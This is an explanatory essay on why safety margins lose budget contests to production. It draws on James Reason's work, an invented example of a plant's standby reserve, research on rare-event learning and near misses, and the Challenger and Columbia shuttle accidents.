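# Production versus protection: why safety margins lose budget contests

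## Two claims on one budget

Production versus protection is a theme in safety science, the study of how accidents arise in organizations and how to prevent them. A refinery has to make fuel without blowing up, and an airline has to fly its timetable without crashing. Production and safety draw on the same money, equipment, people and time, so they compete. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) claimed that production tends to win, for reasons that would hold even in a company full of people who care about safety. The returns on production are fairly certain, quick and clear, while the result of successful spending on safety is an absence of accidents.

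If Reason is right, companies will tend to forgo safety measures that would pay for themselves. If he is wrong, or only partly right, many complaints about thin safety budgets amount to saying that safety costs money and people want more safety. Telling these two situations apart requires some terms.

### The basic terms

*Production* is whatever an organization does to deliver its output, such as refining fuel, flying passengers or generating power. *Protection* is whatever it does to prevent accidents or limit their harm. On a chemical site, protection includes relief valves, containment walls, inspections, emergency drills and the second operator on the night shift. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, calls engineered defences "hard" and those that consist of paper and people "soft". Soft defences are easier to cut, because a site manager under pressure to meet a quarterly target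 can postpone a drill with one email, while a containment wall stays in place once it is built.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, uses the same two words. The "management dilemma" section of its *Safety Management Manual* explains that controls on risk take money, time and resources, so an airline may go out of business if it puts too much into them or have an accident if it puts in too little. Some spending avoids this dilemma, and ICAO gives the example of new equipment that is both more efficient and more reliable than the old. Spending that improves only safety is harder to justify in a budget meeting.

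A *safety margin* is the distance between how people normally run a system and the point at which it fails. If operators run a pressure vessel at 10 bar, the regulator permits 14, and the vessel would burst at 20, the margin is 10 bar. Not all engineers use the term this way, and *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005), by a working group of reactor specialists at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, concedes that it is "fuzzy". Some engineers count only the distance between the legal limit and the point of failure, which is 6 bar for the vessel. Others also count the 4 bar between normal running and the legal limit. The whole distance is more useful for questions about budgets, because a company can use up those 4 bar by running the vessel harder without breaking any rule. The working group had a similar worry about nuclear plants, whose owners were raising reactors' power,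 extending their working lives and leaving fuel in for longer. Such changes can reduce the original margins while the plant still meets every regulatory requirement.

A *reserve* is staff, equipment, money or time that an organization keeps beyond what normal output needs, and that maintains a safety margin. For example, *Fuel supply* (eCFR, 1964), the US rule for domestic airlines, requires an airliner to take off with enough fuel to reach its destination, fly on to the most distant alternate airport if the flight requires one, and then cruise for another 45 minutes. The extra fuel is the reserve, and the extra flying time is the margin. On an ordinary flight, that fuel is still in the tanks at landing.

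Carrying extra fuel costs money, because a heavier plane burns more. Kang (2017), in *Changing Fuel Loading Behavior to Improve Airline Fuel Efficiency*, estimated that six major US airlines would have saved $1.16 billion in 2012 by not carrying fuel that they did not use. The savings ranged from $42 million at one airline to $605 million at another. The total does not measure waste, because nobody knows before take-off which flights will need the extra fuel. Kang did think that dispatchers load some fuel unnecessarily, so a reserve can be too big as well as too small. An analyst can price the fuel closely, but it would be far harder to put a figure on the crashes that it prevented.

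The last term is the *hazard rate*, the probability of a serious accident per year of operation. If a hundred similar plants each have a hazard rate of 2%, then on average two of them will have a serious accident in a given year. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, compares such a rate to a speedometer reading, which can change from one instant to the next. (Strictly, NIST uses the term for things that fail once and leave service for good, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for things that restart after repairs, as a plant might. The difference matters little when the accident would wreck the plant.) Unlike a car's speed, a plant's hazard rate can't be read from a dial, so managers have to estimate it.

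### What Reason claimed

Most of the 1990 paper is about where disasters begin. Reason looked at cases such as the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986 and the loss of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* off Zeebrugge in 1987, and argued that the people at the controls had inherited weaknesses that designers and senior managers created long before. A few short paragraphs discuss how senior managers divide limited resources. Reason states there that production and safety are compatible in the long term but conflict in the short term, because resources given to one are not available to the other, and that managers will tend to settle the conflict in favour of production.

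*In Search of Safety*, a chapter of Reason's later book *The Human Contribution*, describes two imperatives for every commercial organization, to keep its risks as low as possible and to stay in business. Over thirty years these are largely compatible, because an explosion stops production and a bankrupt company cannot pay its inspectors. They conflict on a given afternoon when the crew can either finish inspecting the valves or restart the unit.

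James Reason gives two explanations for why production wins. One is that its results are easier to predict. A refinery that buys a bigger pump can forecast quite well how much more fuel it will ship, but it cannot forecast how many accidents a second inspector would prevent. Chance plays a large part in accidents, so a careless company can go years without one and a careful company can still have one.

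The other reason is the quality of feedback, the information decision-makers get about results. News about production arrives fast, is hard to misread, and is pleasant when it is good. News about safety is, in Reason's words, "largely negative, intermittent, often deceptive", and decision-makers may focus on it only after a major accident or a run of incidents. The organizational theorist Karl Weick called success in safety a "dynamic non-event", meaning that people work hard to produce a result in which nothing happens.

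These reasons are distinct because certainty is about what a manager can predict before spending the money, while feedback is about what the manager learns afterwards. Better forecasts would not make up for a lack of feedback. A manager can be quite sure that a sprinkler system will put out a fire and still go twenty years without any sign that it was worth installing.

The 1990 paper provides little evidence for a claim about budgets. It cites one workshop paper for the point about certainty and nothing for the point about feedback. Its main data come from an industry analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants, which identified 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8% of those causes, which supports Reason's view of where errors start but is irrelevant to how companies divide their money.

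Accident cases provide more direct evidence of the conflict between production and safety. When the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour with its bow doors open, the crew was overworked and understaffed, and management was pressing hard to keep ships on a tight docking schedule. But public inquiries investigate ferries that sink, so a company that resisted the same pressure and lost no ship leaves no report to cite. A list of disasters therefore cannot show how often production wins.

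Reason also wrote that production tends to win, with exceptions, and the later chapter describes when they occur. Managers move money towards safety after an accident or a bad fright, then "forget to be afraid" and start to move it back. On this account, production wins during quiet periods, which is most of the time at a well-defended plant. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason argued that the same general principles apply to banks and insurance companies as much as to nuclear plants and chemical works.

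### What "losing" could mean

A complaint that safety loses out at an oil company could be about the *share* of the budget that safety gets, which is smaller than production's. This is true almost everywhere, and there is nothing wrong with it, because an oil company exists to produce oil. Similarly, nobody expects an airline to spend as much on safety inspectors as on fuel, crews and aircraft.

The complaint could instead be about the *level* of spending, meaning that safety gets less than it used to. The drop may be bad news, or the site may have replaced a toxic solvent with a harmless one and no longer need the gas alarms.

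Or the complaint could be that safety gets *less than its expected benefit justifies*. In that case, the company is not paying for some protective measure that would cost less than the losses it would prevent, weighted by their probability. Of these complaints, only this one describes an error. A company can make it while the safety budget is large and growing, for instance by doubling a plant's throughput and hiring one more inspector. It can also make the opposite error and pay for protection that costs more than it is worth. ICAO warns that excessive spending on risk controls can make the whole activity unprofitable, and it treats cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis as a normal part of choosing controls.

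An analyst can calculate shares and levels of safety spending from a company's accounts, but must estimate expected benefit. That requires the hazard rate, the amount by which the measure would lower it, and the cost of an accident that has not happened. The figures people quote about safety budgets are therefore likely to be shares and levels, although the claim worth testing is about benefit. Finding that a company spends 3% of its budget on safety doesn't show whether that is enough without an estimate of what another 1% would have bought.

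### A plant with a costly reserve

An imaginary plant makes the calculation concrete. All the figures are invented for illustration.

The plant pays $2 million a year for a reserve, say a standby cooling system and the crew who keep it ready. Without the reserve the hazard rate is 2%. With it the rate is 0.5%. A serious accident costs $400 million, counting everybody's losses and not only the company's. The loss that the reserve can be expected to avoid each year is the drop in the hazard rate times the cost of an accident:

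(2% − 0.5%) × $400 million = 1.5% × $400 million = $6 million

The reserve is therefore worth three times its price. Setting out both options in full gives the same answer:

| Per year | With the reserve | Without the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the reserve | $2 million | $0 |
| Hazard rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected accident loss | $2 million | $8 million |
| Expected total cost | $4 million | $8 million |

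A manager who drops the reserve saves $2 million a year and takes on $6 million a year of expected loss, so the plant is $4 million a year worse off. In a year without an accident, though, the accounts will show only the $2 million saving.

The case for the reserve does not depend on precise estimates. The reserve would still pay for itself if an accident cost only $134 million, or if it lowered the hazard rate by just over half a percentage point instead of one and a half. The calculation is also a little conservative, because it treats a 2% chance of losing $400 million as no worse than a certain loss of $8 million. Owners whom an accident would ruin might sensibly pay more than $8 million to avoid that risk.

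The same arithmetic also limits how much safety is worth buying. Suppose the engineers ask for a second reserve at the same price. The hazard rate is now 0.5%, so even a perfect second reserve could avoid only 0.5% of $400 million, or $2 million a year, and would at best break even. In the accounts, refusing the second reserve and cutting the first both look like a sensible saving of $2 million, but only cutting the first underfunds safety.

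Nobody who saw these numbers would cut the first reserve. If Reason's claim describes a real error, the people who set the budget must not be getting this calculation from the engineers who could do it. Four things could explain why: how much of the reserve's effect those people can see, what they infer from years in which nothing went wrong, how their employer rewards them, and how cuts that each seem harmless add up.

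## What decision makers see, and what they do not

Suppose the plant spends $2 million on a larger pump and $2 million on the reserve in the same year. By the end of the pump's first day, the flow meter shows how much more product the plant is making. The sales office sees the extra product within weeks, and the finance director sees the extra income at the end of the quarter. Price changes and breakdowns in other equipment blur the figures a little, but an engineer can compare the flow before and after and say fairly exactly what the pump added.

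Managers see the reserve's cost first, then the monthly tests, in which the crew starts the standby cooling system, watches it run and shuts it down. A good test shows that the reserve works, but not that the plant needed it. Where the pump yields extra product, the reserve prevents an accident about once every 67 years on the figures in the example (1 divided by 1.5%). Even then, the managers may never hear of it, because the standby system takes over when the main cooling fails and the shift log shows only that the temperature rose and fell. If somebody reports such a near miss, it is good evidence for the reserve.

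| | $2 million on the pump | $2 million on the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | More product on the flow meter | The bill |
| Wait until the benefit shows | Hours | 67 years on average |
| Noise | Prices and breakdowns, which engineers can mostly allow for | In any one year, chance decides almost everything |
| Who gets the good news | Operators, sales, finance, directors | The crew that runs the tests |

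One year's accident record is a poor guide to whether a plant needs its reserve. The plant has a 99.5% chance of getting through a year without a serious accident if it keeps the reserve, and a 98% chance if it doesn't. If the owner ran two such plants, one with the reserve and one without, there would be a 97.5% chance that neither had a serious accident in the first year. The plant without the reserve would then look better run because it cost less.

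The poor feedback on safety is partly a result of what companies choose to measure, so managers can improve it. Most companies already count accidents and injuries. Reason proposed further channels that would tell senior people about unsafe acts, and about weaknesses in departments such as training and maintenance, before anybody got hurt. Companies rarely had channels for reporting the departmental weaknesses. Reason also cited research in which a good safety information system was the second-best way to tell safe companies from unsafe ones, after top management's concern with safety.

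Managers who receive bad news may still dismiss it or put it off. Reason described "filters" that protect managers from bad news. Managers blame a poor safety record on careless operators, then reassure themselves by listing all the safety devices they have installed. In other cases, they notice the problem but give priority to other business. Shortly before Barings Bank collapsed in 1995, its London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office. The treasurer later admitted, in words Reason quotes, that "there was always something else more pressing".

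### Why steady results look effortless

A safe outcome, Weick's "dynamic non-event", goes unnoticed because everybody expected it. The work behind it is just as hard to see. The temperature in a reactor vessel stays level because operators keep adjusting valves and mechanics keep replacing worn seals, but a chart in the head office shows the same flat line whether it took forty adjustments a shift or none.

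Reason explains Weick's point that people who see nothing presume that nothing is happening, and that this will continue if they act as before. But a manager who cuts the number of mechanics is not acting as before, even though the chart will look the same for months.

The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* relied on a similar inference. According to *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, another chapter of Reason's *The Human Contribution*, the ship used "negative reporting", in which the captain assumed the bow doors were shut unless told otherwise. Nobody on the bridge could check directly. Management had refused a request for warning lights there because of the expense, and the company later fitted them to its other ferries for a few hundred pounds each. That price makes the refusal look absurd in hindsight, but every earlier voyage on which a captain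 heard nothing and sailed safely had added to the evidence that silence was good enough.

Miners and builders work close to visible, deadly hazards, and Reason thought that most of them stay wary even where their employer's safety culture is poor. In nuclear plants and modern aircraft, many layers of defence keep accidents rare but also hide the workings of the system from the people who run it. If that is right, improving protection makes feedback worse, and a reserve looks most like waste in the best-defended plants.

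Weick (1987) drew on air traffic control and NASA in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* and recommended, among other things, that organizations praise reliability. Praise gives people something to notice on a day when nothing went wrong.

### Learning from small samples

Even someone who pays close attention will usually not see a rare event in a small number of trials. If a dangerous event has a 1% chance of happening in each independent trial, the chance that it doesn't happen in ten trials is 0.99^10, or about 90%. So about nine in ten observers will not see it in ten trials, and more than a third will still not have seen it after a hundred.

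Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the general rule. If an event has probability *p*, most samples will miss it altogether as long as the number of trials is below

log(0.5) / log(1 − *p*)

An event with a 5% chance per trial is more likely than not to have occurred by the 14th trial. For the plant without its reserve, where the hazard rate is 2% a year, it takes a little over 34 years to reach even odds of an accident. A manager could drop the reserve at the start of a career and retire from the same plant, probably without ever seeing the accident.

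Samples that do contain the event can mislead too. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a source in which an event has a 10% chance on each draw. The expected number of sightings is two. Of the 1,000 people, 285 will see the event exactly twice, 323 will see it more often, and 392 will see it once or never. The average across all of them is correct, but more people will underestimate the danger than overestimate it, and this imbalance grows as the event becomes rarer.

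The experiment in the same paper tested how people use such samples. The psychologists asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half the students read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

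One of the six problems resembles the decision about the reserve. The students could lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by clicking. Luck in sampling mattered a great deal. Of the 25 students who clicked, 12 saw the big loss less often than its true frequency, and all 12 gambled. Only 6 of the other 13, who saw it at least as often as its true frequency, did so.

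Across the six problems, readers and clickers differed by an average of 36 percentage points, in every problem in the direction expected if clickers gave rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this the description-experience gap. Much of it came from short samples. The typical student stopped after about 15 clicks across the two buttons, and 78% of samples contained the rare event less often than its true probability implied. Students also seemed to give more weight to what they had seen most recently, since the second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices and the first half only 59%.

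With 25 students in each group for each problem, 36 points was a rough estimate, and later work found a smaller gap. In 2018 Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and on the same measure it nearly vanished when both options were gambles. For the plant, the price of the reserve is certain, but a plant that pays it still has a 0.5% hazard rate. Strictly, both options are therefore gambles, and the 20-point figure may overstate the gap for the plant's choice.

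Researchers have argued for two decades about what the gap means. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) sets out the dispute. One camp held that a different theory of choice was needed for people who learn from experience. Fox and Hadar replied in 2006 that the clickers had simply seen different odds from the readers, because small samples leave out rare events. Wulff and colleagues found evidence for both views. Sampling error was the largest cause, and in more than a third of cases people had stopped before seeing every possible outcome. But a gap remained when experimenters arranged for people to see the rare event about as often as its probability implied.

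Recent work suggests that "experience" may be too broad a label. *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025) compared two ways of learning by experience. When people could learn the full range of outcomes, they preferred options with a rare large gain to options with a rare large loss, as people who read the odds usually do. When they learned by choosing repeatedly between options, the preference disappeared or reversed. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits the plant rather well. The managers lack a view of the full range of possible outcomes, and another quiet year does not give them one.

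There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. In the late 1990s, most people who bought a new car in Israel paid extra for a radio with a detachable front panel, which they could take with them to deter thieves. Yechiam, Erev and Barron reported in 2006 that most owners had stopped detaching the panel after two weeks. They had bought the protection once, after thinking about theft, but keeping it working required a small daily chore with no visible benefit. The plant's managers are in the same position once they own a standby cooling system and must keep paying its crew.

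The experiments would predict what happened with the radios, but this does not prove that the owners made a mistake. Some may have found the chore more tiresome than they expected and reasonably decided it was not worth the trouble. A plant that kept its cooling system but let the crew go would still list the system among its safety devices.

### When somebody writes down the odds

So far the evidence favours Reason. But a hazardous plant usually has engineers who can estimate its risks, and people who read odds tend to make the opposite error, giving rare events too much weight. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Erev recounts, people chose between a certain loss of 5 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The two are equal on average, yet only 20% took the gamble. *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies* (2026) found the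 same error in two new experiments with described odds. A manager who behaved like these people would pay for the reserve, and might also pay for the unnecessary second reserve.

Managers have written odds and also see results. Erev describes an experiment in which people had both. They chose 25 times between losing 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, and they knew the odds throughout. Before they saw any results, 49% chose the gamble. After five rounds with feedback, 65% did. The results added no information about the odds, but in most rounds people saw that they could have kept their money by gambling.

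This is probably the most relevant experiment for a budget meeting, and it suggests that a risk report won't settle the matter. The effect is moderate, however. The group moved from an even split to about two to one, and both options cost the same on average, so nobody lost anything by switching. The rounds also came quickly, whereas a plant gets one result a year and its engineers can present the estimate again each time the budget is set. No experiment described here shows whether five quiet years weaken the influence of a written estimate as five quick rounds did.

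The wording of the estimate may matter as much as whether it is given at all. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that people protect themselves according to how probable a hazard is, more than how bad it would be, and tend to ignore very small probabilities. Drivers who think about one trip at a time see a risk too small to bother with. The plant's engineers could describe the risk of a serious accident without the reserve as about 1 in 18,000 on any given day, 2% a year, or 45% over thirty years, all of which express the same hazard rate. With the reserve, the thirty-year figure is 14%. A manager who hears only the daily figure may dismiss the risk, as drivers do when they consider a single trip.

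### From students to plant managers

The laboratory choices were nearly even. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, the better option was ahead by 0.2 points. The plant's reserve is worth three times its price, so a manager who has the engineers' estimate would have to give the risk less than a third of its proper weight before cutting the reserve seemed worthwhile. A bias that tips a nearly even choice might not be strong enough to distort the manager's judgment that much.

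The size of the benefit offers no such protection when the manager has no estimate. Someone who has never seen an accident and goes entirely by experience gives accidents a weight of zero, so no reserve seems worth buying, however cheap. It therefore matters a great deal whether the engineers' figures reach the person who sets the budget. The laboratory evidence is a much better guide to managers who never get those figures than to managers who do.

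Real managers also have reasons to doubt a written estimate. The students could trust the odds on their screens because the experimenters controlled them. An engineer's 2% depends on assumptions about pumps, weather and people, and a director who has seen ten uneventful years might reasonably wonder whether it is too high. A director who simply wants the money can use the same doubt as an easy excuse.

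Laboratory findings on how people react to actual losses are harder to apply to companies. Erev reports that after a rare large loss, people were least likely to choose cautiously about three rounds later and most likely to do so 11 to 16 rounds later. Reason, by contrast, described a burst of spending straight after an accident. The difference may arise because companies face pressure from inquiries, lawyers and regulators that students choosing between two buttons do not.

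A manager can make a careless decision about safety and still care about it. *The effect of unpleasant experiences on evaluation and behavior* found that people's evaluations are more sensitive to rare bad events than their decisions are. A plant manager may therefore say sincerely in a survey that a serious accident is the worst thing the plant faces, and then cut the reserve that week. Surveys of how much managers care about safety are poor evidence of how they will divide a budget.

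The organization also has more experience to draw on than any one of its managers. Someone who runs one plant gains one plant-year of experience each year. An insurer that covers fifty similar plants, none with a reserve, gains fifty, and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one serious accident in any given year. To the insurer, the hazard is a regular expense. The strength of the asymmetry therefore depends on who sets the safety budget, and it should be greatest when each plant manager does so knowing only that plant's history.

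Even a perfect reasoner could be misled by the accident log. Suppose one takes over the plant after the reserve has gone and has no other source of information. After ten years there is an 82% chance that the log is still empty, compared with 95% if the reserve had stayed. An empty log is likely in either case, so it is weak evidence about which hazard rate is the true one. The reasoner would be right to lower the estimate of the danger somewhat in response, but in this plant that would make the estimate less accurate. Better reasoning could not prevent the error, because the log does not contain the information needed to avoid it.

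A perfect reasoner, however, would not assume that an accident that has never happened cannot happen, or revise odds already known for certain after five years without an accident. Those errors are psychological, and so, in part, is the habit of looking at too little evidence. The students could have kept clicking if they were willing to spend the time, but most stopped early. A plant manager cannot produce more years of experience on demand, but can ask the engineers for an estimate or other companies for their accident records. A perfect reasoner would do so before touching the reserve.

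The two problems need different remedies. Better data would help with the missing information, but people in Erev's experiment increasingly chose the gamble even though they could see the exact odds. A fixed rule can protect a safety margin even when knowing the odds does not. For example, an airline dispatcher must load 45 minutes of reserve fuel for the next flight, even after seeing thousands of flights land with theirs unused.

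## Why accident-free years are read as proof of excess

Suppose the plant has run for twenty years with its reserve and has never had a serious accident. A new director looks at the $2 million a year and argues like this:

1. Nothing has gone wrong in twenty years.
2. So the chance of a serious accident must be small.
3. So the plant has more protection than it needs and can drop the standby cooling system.

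A *clean record* is a period of operation without a serious accident. Both inferences the director draws from one are faulty, though much the same argument is usually right when someone cancels a gym membership after a year of never going. Twenty years is very little data about an event with a yearly probability of a percent or two, so the record does not show that the danger is small. Even if the danger is small, the reserve may be what keeps it small.

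### A record made with the reserve running

The twenty accident-free years are evidence about how safe the plant is with a standby cooling system. The director wants to know how safe it would be without one, but nobody has run it that way. The director could be right that the plant is safe today and still make an accident four times as likely by removing the system.

People who stay dry under an umbrella know it worked because they can hear the rain. The plant could get similar evidence from a log of every time the main cooling failed and the standby system prevented an accident. But the standby system prevents an accident in only 1.5% of years, so even a perfect log has a 74% chance of being empty after twenty years.

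AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, written for occupational health specialists, compares precautions, as most people experience them, to snapping one's fingers to keep the elephants away. There are no elephants, so the snapping looks pointless. Engineers who cite twenty accident-free years as proof that the reserve works are making the same argument as the finger-snapper, because the record could also mean that no accident was ever likely or that the plant was lucky.

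### Twenty years is a small sample

To give the director a better case, suppose the company owns another plant, identical except that it never had a standby cooling system, and that this plant has also run for twenty years without a serious accident. This record is at least about the right kind of plant. The director now holds that the standby system makes no difference, and that the hazard rate is 0.5% with it or without it. The engineers stand by their estimate of 2% without it. Each view gives a probability for what happened:

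- If the director is right, the chance of twenty clean years is 0.995^20, or about 90%.
- If the engineers are right, it is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

The ratio of these two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, measures how strongly the evidence favours one view over the other. Here it is about 1.36; a ratio of 1 would mean the evidence favours neither view.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the odds someone gave beforehand by the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should now give the director a 58% chance of being right, and someone who started at one chance in five should move to about one in four. Twenty accident-free years is half a career, but it shifts the estimate by less than ten percentage points in either case. If a hundred plants had a true hazard rate of 2% a year, about 67 of them would reach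 their twentieth year with a clean record, and all of their directors could make the same argument.

Each further clean year multiplies the odds in the director's favour by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, so it would take about 152 clean years for the evidence to favour the director by ten to one. In any given year, an accident is four times as likely if the engineers are right, so a single accident multiplies the odds in their favour by four. It would take about 91 clean years to cancel that out.

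Weak evidence can still change a decision if the decision is close. The reserve is worth $6 million a year if the engineers are right and nothing if the director is right. It costs $2 million, so it is worth buying if the engineers have at least a one-in-three chance of being right. Somebody who began at even odds would still give the engineers 42% after twenty clean years, which makes the reserve worth about $2.5 million a year. It would take about 46 clean years, 26 more than the director has, before the reserve was no longer worth buying, and even that result depends on the invented second plant.

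### The rule of three

That calculation compared two specific hazard rates. A manager with no estimates might ask the simpler question of how high a hazard rate the record rules out.

If the hazard rate is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention is to reject any rate that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies

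(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log(0.05), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For twenty years it gives 3/20, or 15%, slightly above the exact answer of 14% because the approximation is less accurate for small samples. The table gives exact answers for records of different lengths, where a trial could be a year, a flight or a test.

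| Trials without a failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 | Above 53% |
| 20 | Above 14% |
| 150 | Above 2% |
| 600 | Above 0.5% |
| 3 million | Above 1 in a million |

At a hazard rate of 14%, the plant would lose an average of $56 million a year. Nobody believes it is this dangerous, but that belief rests on knowledge of how the plant works, because the record alone can't rule the rate out. Showing from the record alone that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 600 accident-free years. However, the 14% is an upper limit, not an estimate. The twenty years are also compatible with a hazard rate of zero, so they don't support the engineers' case either.

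NASA's official confidence in the space shuttle exceeded what its flight record could support. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, the agency declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches. At 95% confidence, four launches without a failure rule out only failure rates above 53%. The program had completed 24 flights by January 1986, when *Challenger* broke apart and killed its crew, and those flights ruled out only rates above about 12%.

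In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA staff's estimates of the risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. The flight record could not have settled the disagreement. The chance of 24 flights without a loss is 79% if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were, so the record favored the managers' estimate by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3.

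The managers' figure therefore had to come from somewhere else. Feynman found NASA officials arguing that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

### Fine-tuning the odds

After a long run of successes, people have to decide what it implies for the next attempt. *Challenger* (Starbuck and Milliken, 1988) uses the shuttle to examine rival theories. On one theory, a success leaves the odds unchanged, as with rolls of a fair die. On another, success is a sign of competence, so the next success is more likely than people had thought. On a third, success makes people careless, so the next failure is more likely.

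Most of these beliefs can lead a manager to a smaller reserve. A manager who takes success as a sign of competence may conclude that the plant is safer than it needs to be and use up the surplus by cutting a test or running the equipment harder. One who thinks the odds never change may think next year will probably be as quiet as the last twenty and see no reason to refuse the saving, though the saving itself changes the odds. The belief that success breeds carelessness ought to protect the reserve, but it is easier to believe about other people. A manager who holds it may respond with a stern memo to the crew and leave the budget unchanged.

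Starbuck and Milliken called this process fine-tuning. Engineers and managers have different responsibilities and partly inconsistent goals, and both try to learn from experience. An engineer responsible for whether a seal holds wants a thick one, while a manager responsible for cost and schedule questions the thickness. Every successful flight strengthens the manager's argument. In Starbuck and Milliken's account, people keep adjusting the system to fit what they think they have learned, and the true probability of success falls as their confidence rises, until a serious failure occurs.

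This is a persuasive description of *Challenger* but too strong as a general law, because nobody would have written a paper about an organization that trimmed its margins and stopped in time. Trimming until something breaks can also be a good way to find out how much reserve is enough. A supermarket can cut its stock of milk a little each week until a shelf runs empty, then add some back. This annoys a few customers and gives an answer within days. At the plant, the same experiment costs $400 million and takes an average of fifty years after the cut to produce a result. Managers who learned their trade in businesses like supermarkets, where trimming works, may carry the habit into businesses where it doesn't.

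### How people read a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. Where accidents are decades apart, near misses are some of the best evidence available, which is why Reason wanted companies to collect data on them.

In the dispute between the director and the engineers, one near miss would be stronger evidence than a century of quiet years. The director believes the standby system makes no difference. If the main cooling failed one night, the standby system took over, and the engineers could show that the reactor would otherwise have overheated, that would prove the director wrong.

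Many people treat a near miss as a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings for the near miss and the success, but significantly different ratings for the failure, so the raters were giving the manager credit for luck. Dillon and Tinsley thought the manager and the organization both missed a chance to learn as a result.

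Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Students ran the daily operations of a simulated vehicle, with payoffs that depended on the results, and could look up estimates of the chance of wheel damage. All the students received data on failures. Published screenshots from one experiment show that one group's introduction ended with an extra paragraph about earlier near misses, which the comparison group did not see. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

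Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about near misses felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their numerical estimate of the probability of failure. This fits poorly with the idea that they were simply learning from the data, although someone who hears that a system has survived several close calls perhaps should lower their estimate of the risk. The researchers speculated that the feeling of risk comes from associations and the number from applying rules, so one can change without the other. If so, the plant's engineers could include their 2% in every budget paper and have everybody agree with it, and the directors could still grow more relaxed each year.

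Near misses can also frighten people into action. Dillon's *Close encounters*, a later account of the research, distinguishes two ways of seeing the same event. Suppose a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents may remember a disaster that did not happen, which suggests that the city can withstand such storms, or one that almost happened, which suggests that the city is exposed. Dillon calls the first a "resilient" near miss and the second a "vulnerable" one. People who saw the event as resilient were less likely to protect themselves against the next hazard, but information about the harm it nearly caused counteracted this effect.

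Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin drew the same distinction in a 2012 paper, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. According to the part of its abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and made riskier decisions. Expertise seems to offer limited protection. In studies of floods and hurricanes by the same three researchers, reported in Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after a near miss.

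Much of this research relies on hypothetical scenarios, and people facing a real storm may act differently. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents left before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran approached later that year, and the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions. So near misses do not always make people complacent, and Dillon's distinction may explain some of the difference.

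The space shuttle program had many near misses. On some flights, hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case a third of the way through the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when it was cut a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman thought this a strange use of the term. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. The rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight. In Dillon's terms, officials mistook a vulnerable near miss for a resilient one.

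NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam debris struck it during launch. ScienceBlog reports that foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. The researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better, and made more use of them, when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects. *Columbia* flew in a period of low reporting. This suggests that managers partly determine how many warnings they receive. A manager who makes clear that schedules matter most will see fewer near misses in the log, and may take the short log as further evidence that the plant is safe.

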